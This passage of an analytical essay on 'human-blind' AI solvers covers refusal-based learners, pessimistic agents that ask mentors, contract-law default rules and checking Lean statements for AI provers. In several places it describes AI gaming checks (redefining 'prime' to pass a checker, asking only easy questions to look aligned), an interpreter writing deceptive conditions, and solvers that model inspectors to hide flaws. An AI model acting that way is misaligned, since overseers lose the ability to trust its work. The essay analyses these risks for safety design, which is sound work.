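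Sayedi and colleagues show how much a learner can reduce its refusals if it is allowed a few errors. Their learner gives the majority answer when only a few hypotheses disagree with it, and refuses only when the minority is large. If the majority answer is wrong, only the few hypotheses in the minority remain, so the learner needs few refusals after that. The table gives their bounds for 10,000 hypotheses.

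| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals needed |
|---|---|
| none | 9,999 |
| one | about 141 |
| two | about 65 |

Most of the refusals and questions therefore come from the requirement that the rule never be wrong. Someone who wants sorted price lists would probably accept one bad list to avoid thousands of questions, but someone who orders a bridge would not accept a bad one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) deals with the harder case, in which some mistakes are permanent. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, and the further assumption that lessons carry over between similar situations, both the agent's average shortfall and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink towards zero.

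All these guarantees apply to a long series of decisions in which the right answers stay the same. A person who submits one specification and never comes back gets only the early part of the series, where the refusals occur.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

A solver can also act under disagreement by choosing whatever does best in the worst case. Inverse reward design used this rule to keep a robot out of lava. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine it with asking for help. Their agent works from *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what rewards it will receive. A world-model thus includes a view of what counts as success, as a reading does. At each step, the agent does the following:

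1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each world-model.
2. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold β, such as 95%.
3. It values each plan according to whichever of these models is worst for it, and picks the plan with the highest value.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if a rough estimate suggests that the mentor would do much better.

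Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers never thought of.

The proof relies on the collection containing a certain model for any event that has not yet happened, such as a vase breaking. This model matches the real world exactly until a vase breaks, after which all rewards are zero forever. Since no vase has broken, the agent's observations fit this model as well as the true one. If β is high enough to keep this model among those the agent considers, every plan that breaks a vase has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks its mentor.

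This is much better than relying on someone to write "don't break the vase", because the collection includes every model up to some level of computational complexity, and so covers vases, ice and dust without anyone listing them. But strong protection requires extreme caution. The chance that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the starting probability of the model that sets rewards to zero after that event. If w is one in a thousand, lowering this bound to 1% requires a β of 99.999%.

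The agent is also impractical, because nobody can carry out its calculation except with very simple collections of models. The collection must include a model of the true world. The guarantee that the agent will match its mentor has no time limit, so matching might take far too long to be useful.

For a human-blind AI, the treatment of novelty is probably a bigger problem. The proof covers useful events as well as harmful ones, since the agent can't rule out a world in which curing a disease for the first time sets all rewards to zero. Cohen and Hutter also show that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take approaches zero. The agent can still beat the mentor by choosing better among the things the mentor might do. If the mentor tosses a coin between two actions and one earns twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour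 the better one. Being limited to the mentor's actions might suit a system that runs a power station, but people want human-blind AI largely to invent things no mentor would have tried.

### What contract law does with gaps

Courts have long filled gaps in documents that other people wrote. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares faulty reward functions to incomplete contracts, and gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the buyer presumably did not mean to pay for rotten peas. If the parties go to court over something the contract doesn't mention, the court applies a default rule.

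Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argue in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that default rules can serve two purposes. A *majoritarian default* gives the parties what most people in their position would have agreed to. A *penalty default* gives at least one party a result it doesn't want, so that the parties have a reason to state their wishes in advance. American sales law has an example of each. If a contract leaves out the price, the court can supply a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Nobody signs a contract to buy nothing, so this rule gives the parties a reason to write down a quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court can work one out later.

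A stored ranking of common requests is a majoritarian default, while refusal is a penalty default because almost no author wants it. The list rule applies the penalty only when readings conflict, so an author whose omission makes no difference never faces it.

Rules that refuse need less information about people than rules that fill the gap, which matters for human-blind AI. A court has to find out what buyers and sellers usually pay before it can supply a reasonable price, but it can refuse to enforce a contract without a quantity just by seeing that the number is missing. Similarly, a solver can refuse without knowing which reading is most common.

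A penalty works only if it falls on someone who has the missing information. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill lost profits. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since the carrier could not have foreseen them. Ayres and Gertner treat this as a penalty default, because it gives a customer who knows that a delay would be unusually costly a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. An author who has a preference about repeated numbers but forgot to mention it is in much the same position. But the prospect of a refusal does nothing for an author who never considered repeated numbers, unless the refusal comes with a question about them.

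Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a very different lesson from contracts. They regard gaps in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable, since designers can't foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. Contracts work anyway, they argue, because laws and customs supply *implied terms*. If you pay a worker for each box they carry across a room and a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker knows that people would blame them for breaking the vase.

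They conclude that an aligned AI will need the same ability to predict what a community would condemn, which is close to the opposite of making it human-blind. They distinguish this ability from learning what an individual wants, so the system would not necessarily need a model of any particular auditor. But the ability would still let it predict much of what its overseers would object to, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep that information out of the system.

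Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give cases that are awkward for any fixed rule. The boxes might contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would stop them from recovering. A solver with both readings on its list and no way around the vase would stop and ask while the patients wait for the equipment, so refusing is conservative only if doing nothing is fairly harmless.

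### Who writes the list of readings

The rule protects an author only if the list contains the author's reading. Lahiri shows how easily a reading can be left out. "Remove duplicates" might mean keeping one copy of each number, so that (1, 2, 3, 2, 4) becomes (1, 2, 3, 4). It might also mean removing every number that has a duplicate, which leaves (1, 3, 4). For the input (3, 1, 1), the second meaning gives (3), which does not appear in the table of readings above. A solver working from that table would ask whether to keep both 1s. An author who wanted (3) would say no, and the solver would confidently return (1, 3).

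More questions don't help in such cases, because a distinguishing input separates only the programs on the list. If they all share an omission, they agree, and the solver has nothing to ask. In the test with GPT-4-32k, none of the model's 100 programs was correct for 13% of the tasks, so no series of answers could have led to a correct one. Li and colleagues note that their limit on refusals holds even if the true hypothesis is missing, but that the answers may then be wrong. Because the refusals stop either way, an author could easily think the solver had understood when it hadn't. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the requirement that the learner can represent the truth exactly, but this should help most when something on the list is nearly right.

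Seeing a concrete example such as (1, 1, 3) may still make an author realise that they wanted something else, even though the solver showed it for a different reason. This works for short lists of numbers but much less well for research mathematics. Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 75, for example, did not look suspicious, and a list of readings based on the website's statement might well have omitted the limit on the number of points, as the statement did.

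Adding a reading to the solver's list can turn an answer into a refusal, but never the reverse. Suppose each reading has a 2% chance of conflicting with every answer that satisfies the others. The solver then refuses 18% of tasks with ten such readings, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. Some readings conflict with nearly everything. For example, "The author wants an empty list" is a possible reading of the sorting task, and including it would make the solver refuse to sort any non-empty list.

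Someone therefore has to leave out the silly readings, and recognising them takes some knowledge of people. Software could generate readings mechanically, perhaps by combining conditions such as "same length" and "no repeats", but it could not identify which combinations a person might want. TiCoder avoids the problem by using programs from a language model, which learned from human code what people tend to ask for. That puts an author model back into the system, in the part that writes the list.

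Still, this requires less knowledge than a charitable solver needs, since a charitable solver must know roughly how common each wish is. The list rule needs only a judgement that someone could plausibly want duplicates kept or want them dropped, but not want an empty list. People could make such judgements in advance for common kinds of task and check them line by line, but someone would have to make new ones for each new kind of task.

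### What the solver learns from the answers

The solver learns a little about an author from the author's answers, as it does from corrections. It learns almost nothing about how to persuade anyone from an answer about what (1, 1) should become. But a solver that kept the answers from thousands of tasks could learn which cases authors tend to forget and which questions they tend to get wrong. In TiCoder's user study, half of the people who had to supply the output for (1, 2, 4, 6) made the same mistake, and a manipulative system could use that kind of fact.

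Designers could delete the answers after each task. But the guarantees about asking less over time depend on keeping those answers, so a solver that deletes them would ask the same author the same question about repeated numbers every week. A solver that keeps them needs separate records for authors who want different things, and those records are a model of particular people. A reasonable compromise might be for authors to add their answers to the specification, where anyone can read them, and for the solver to keep nothing else.

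How the solver chooses its questions also matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence that its aims match its designers'. They add that a system could easily exploit a measure based only on the number of questions, by asking about matters on which it already agreed with people and acting without asking on the rest. A rule like TiCoder's, which always picks the most even split, leaves the solver no such choice. But it ignores whether the author is likely to answer correctly, which a solver could judge only by modelling the author.

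## Leaving interpretation to people or to a separate system

A solver that refuses unclear tasks or asks about them still has to notice that they are unclear. A literal solver doesn't have to do this if an *interpreter*, which may be a person or another system, first turns the author's request into a formal statement.

Kumar and Garrabrant would accept this only if people do all the interpreting themselves or leave it to systems that do not model people. Mathematicians who work with AI now divide the labour similarly, but they often break that condition by having a language model trained on human text write the formal statement.

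### From a request to a repaired statement

In mathematics the process usually goes like this:

1. Someone states a problem in ordinary language.
2. The interpreter writes a formal version, usually in Lean.
3. People check that the formal version means what the author meant.
4. The solver searches for a proof of the statement or of its negation.
5. A program checks the proof against the statement.
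6. People ask whether the result answers the original question.
7. If it does not, the interpreter corrects the statement and the solver tries again.

Steps 4 and 5 need no information about what the author wanted. The other steps all depend on it.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs. Its input is a Lean file with a theorem, the definitions the theorem needs and a blank for the proof. Markers show which parts of the file the system may change.

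That boundary must be enforced, because a literal solver could also succeed by altering the question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy. Without this check, a solver could, for example, redefine "prime" and prove something trivial.

With such a checker, nobody has to read the proof, which may be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, and any error of interpretation will be in those few lines.

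### Who writes the statements and who checks them

The collection described in *Formal Conjectures* has grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved ones. Most of the rest are small tests of the definitions, such as checking that a definition of "prime" makes 7 prime and 8 not. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most of the recent ones involve AI tools. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean code with its source, and run the prover AlphaProof on new statements to look for suspicious proofs.

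Errors still get through. The project audited 100 statements, sampled at random from those not marked as open, in its first fixed release. At least 14 did not match their sources:

- Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than the original.

*Formal Conjectures* concludes that this hardly affects its comparison of AI systems, which is reasonable, since only the last three could give a solver undeserved credit. Someone who wanted an answer to the original question would be less satisfied, because all 14 differ from it.

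Using somebody else's statement does not remove the risk either. Alexeev and a colleague had ChatGPT write a Lean proof about another of Erdős's problems, and they relied on an existing *Formal Conjectures* statement to ensure that the proof was of the right theorem. That statement was subtly wrong because it included an infinite case by mistake, according to Lean Zulip's *Erdos 707* (2025), a discussion among Lean users.

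Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put more expert effort into fewer problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. *Formal Conjectures* already had Lean versions of 50. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those. Epoch AI said at the launch that its staff were not Lean experts, that errors might remain, and that it was looking for more reviewers.

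When a problem had several possible readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. Bloom knows Erdős's work very well and did this charitable interpretation once, before any solver started, so a solver can benefit from it without knowing anything about Erdős. Choosing the hardest reading also protects against trivial answers, although it would have been a mistake for problem 124 if Erdős meant the easy version.

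In the first trial, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 between them by 29 October 2026.

At the other extreme, Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini select and translate 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences. As a safeguard, the solver first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. People reviewed the 44 conjectures the system then proved and found no faulty translations. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reused all 492 without further review. Adamczewski thinks that some are probably mistranslated, and that those are probably easier to solve.

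That last point makes it especially valuable to inspect statements after they are solved (step 6). Suppose 3% of statements contain a fault that makes them easy, and a solver solves all of those but only 3% of the sound ones. About half of its accepted proofs will be for faulty statements. If it solves 30% of the sound ones, that share falls to 9%. The faults are concentrated among the solved problems, so people can find many of them by checking relatively few statements. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős statements it attempted, so experts had to compare only those nine with the originals.

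### How faithfully models translate

The best recent measurements come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well-formed, even if its meaning is wrong. Language models then judged each compiling translation against the original.

| Translator | Compiles | Judges accept |
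|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with search tools and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations in the second row were wrong, or 24% of all the statements. The newer models did far better than the table suggests. In a further review, AI models with access to Lean found the translation at fault in only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejections. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbooks' wording. But nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

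One of the confirmed errors comes from a small detail. In the original, a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library assigns an "inverse" of zero to matrices that have no inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

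Research papers are harder to translate than textbooks. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, reports that model-written statements needed expert correction more often than model-written proofs. Separate scores for translation and proof can also overstate how well the two steps work together. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) combined a translator with a reported accuracy of about 97% and a prover that scored 70.8% on the same set of school competition problems. If those figures had carried over, the pair would have solved about 69% of the problems. The paper compared the final proofs with the original English and found that only 34.8% were right. Both systems are now old.

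Better translators also make checking more tedious. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, just 8% are correct. A reviewer who keeps finding false alarms may well stop reading carefully. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) adds that a reviewer can't tell from a verdict on a whole statement which part is wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes testing the consequences of a formal statement, since a wrong statement will often have a consequence that the original does not.

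### An unintended solution as a bug report

A literal solver that uses gaps in a statement is helpful when people treat its answers as tests of that statement. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs automated provers over its collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find faulty statements. They correct the Lean and often tell the original source, so Bloom regularly clarifies the wording on his site too.

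Tsoukalas and colleagues give an example in which the word "density" was ambiguous. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N in the set approaches as N grows. If that share never settles, mathematicians can use the highest or lowest level it keeps returning to, called the upper and lower density. Erdős problem 741 asks about density without saying which kind. AlphaProof Nexus first settled part of the problem for ordinary density, which led the team to change the statement to upper density, and the system settled that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the change reversed the answer, from a disproof to a proof, and that the version with lower density is still open.

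The loop works best when the author is available. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of a problem about functions from Ben Green's list, taking the functions to have real values. Green then explained that he had meant complex values. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, people wrote it up as a formal problem, and the system proved that the counterexample worked. Nobody had to predict what Green would say, and the system didn't need a model of him.

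In the list task, the loop made progress as long as each wrong answer pointed to a missing condition. It stopped too soon when the solver happened to return the right list, because the author then had no wrong answer to show that one last condition was still missing.

The loop reaches the intended task only if people recognise each unintended answer and each repair excludes a whole class of bad answers rather than one example. When the owner of the Outcome Pump banned explosions, the result was another bad answer, a fall from a window. Some tasks are also missing too much context to be worth repairing. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection in which AI agents wrote and reviewed the Lean statements, dropped one problem by hand after two rounds of repair, partly because its original wording survives only in later papers.

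The loop is also better at finding errors that make a problem easier, because these tend to attract solutions, which bring them to someone's attention. An error that makes a problem harder may go unnoticed, because everyone expects the problems on a list of famous open problems to stay unsolved.

### Proofs can be thrown away

Repeated repair is fairly safe in mathematics because a wrong attempt costs little and changes nothing else. Epoch AI's standard limit was $300 per problem, and people can discard a proof that answers the wrong question.

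When people build a faulty design, they may discover the fault through an accident. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest running their transit-planning system on data for an imaginary city first, then on stranger data to see whether its designs still look sensible. This would catch some faults before they do harm, but only those that a simulation or an inspector can reveal. A verified program is somewhere in between. If a sorting program returns empty lists, a programmer will probably notice within minutes, but a rarer fault could stay hidden until a hospital relies on the software.

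The loop also produces a selection effect that Kumar and Garrabrant call "outer-loop optimisation", which they concede occurs even for systems that do not model people. Each round of rejection and debugging removes only the flaws that inspectors can see.

Suppose a solver produces 100 designs, and inspectors approve every one that has no visible flaw.

| | Good | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Approved designs with a hidden flaw |
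|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver does not model inspectors | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| Same solver, harder task | 1 | 98 | 1 | 50% |
| Solver models inspectors, original task | 9 | 81 | 10 | 53% |

In the first row, a city that inspected one design and gave up if it failed would have a 1% chance of building something with a hidden flaw, while a city that kept asking until a design passed would have a 10% chance. This can happen without any solver trying to deceive anyone. In the third row, the solver uses what it knows about inspectors to avoid the flaws they would notice. But the second row is nearly as bad, so blindness to inspectors protects the city much less when good designs are very rare.

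Zhang and colleagues' results include a similar case, with Lean's compiler in place of a human inspector. When GPT-5.2 could see the compiler's error messages and try again, the number of its translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but the share of compiling translations they rejected also rose, from 17% to 37%. Across all the versions with this feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 12% from runs of 19 to 24. Hard statements probably need more steps, so the longer runs did not necessarily cause the lower acceptance rate. Still, repeated correction against a test that does not check meaning can evidently produce many translations that pass the test and have the wrong meaning.

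Engineers could weaken the effect by withholding some tests from the repair process and having new inspectors check the final design. They could also start again after many failures, since a design that passes on the fortieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. Where possible, they should repair the statement instead of retraining the solver, because a new condition in the statement is much easier to inspect than a change inside a trained system.

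### What remains of blindness

If the solver has no model of people but a language model interprets requests for it, the pipeline as a whole contains a detailed model of people, so it fails Kumar and Garrabrant's condition. Keeping the two separate still provides some protection.

Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments about audits and manipulation still apply to the solver, the most technically capable component, though the argument about audits depends on the statement being sound. The interpreter can be much less capable than the solver, because it has to understand what people want from a bridge but doesn't have to invent one.

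Some information about people still reaches the solver through the statement. Entries in *Formal Conjectures* include the original English as a comment, along with names and subject tags. Lean doesn't need the comments, so designers could remove them and replace the names with arbitrary labels. But the solver could then no longer notice when a formula disagrees with its comment, which would make some faults harder to catch. Repairs reveal more about people than comments do, as would authors' answers to questions. Designers would therefore have to erase the solver's memory between rounds and never train it on rejections.

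A more serious problem is that the formal task may contain a model of a person. The interpreter could write a formula that predicts how likely an inspector is to approve a transit plan, then ask for the plan with the highest score. The solver would solve this as ordinary arithmetic and produce a plan fitted to the inspector's judgement without representing the inspector as a person. Kumar and Garrabrant mention that abstract puzzles can encode problems about people. A blind solver may be unable to recognise such puzzles, so someone else has to control which tasks reach it. This is harder if the interpreter can send it tasks freely, because the two together could then do nearly everything a single system that models people could do.

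The interpreter's mistakes end up in the statement, and the checker cannot catch them because it takes the statement as given. If the interpreter had aims of its own, it could use its knowledge of readers to write a condition that looked right but was wrong. Garrabrant's worry about telling helpful from manipulative thoughts would then apply to the interpreter instead of the solver. People can at least read what the interpreter wrote, which helps when a statement is 20 lines long, but a full specification for a transit system could run to thousands of pages.

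A second language model could check the first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. But the researchers caution that this agreement is not independent confirmation, since different language models tend to make related errors.

Leaving all interpretation to people would satisfy Kumar and Garrabrant, but it would be slow, and people also forget conditions, including when they check their own work. Kumar and Garrabrant's other option, an interpreter that does not model people, only partly exists. Provers and consistency checks can show that a statement is trivial, contradictory or open to several answers, but someone who knows what the author wanted still has to choose how to fix it.

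Current practice doesn't show how well the separation would work, because today's solvers aren't ignorant of people either. AlphaProof Nexus runs on Gemini, and users can give it background in English along with the Lean. The closest evidence comes from AlphaProof by itself, a much narrower prover, although nobody designed it to be ignorant of people. It proved 49% of the 100 audited statements from *Formal Conjectures*, while Claude Opus 5 proved 68% with Lean tools and 39% in a single attempt without them. A narrow solver can therefore be useful once someone else has written the statement, at least for problems that people have already solved. On 100 open problems, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus both scored zero in their first runs on modest budgets, so that comparison doesn't show how much being narrow hurts a solver on unsolved problems.
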